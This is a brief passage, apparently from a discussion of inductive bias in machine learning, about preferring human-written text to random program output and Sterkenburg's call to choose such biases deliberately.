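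They also note that text written by people suits human tasks better than the output of random programs does, and hope to learn a distribution over programs that is closer to what people need. Such a distribution would be the kind of inductive bias that Sterkenburg wants researchers to choose deliberately.
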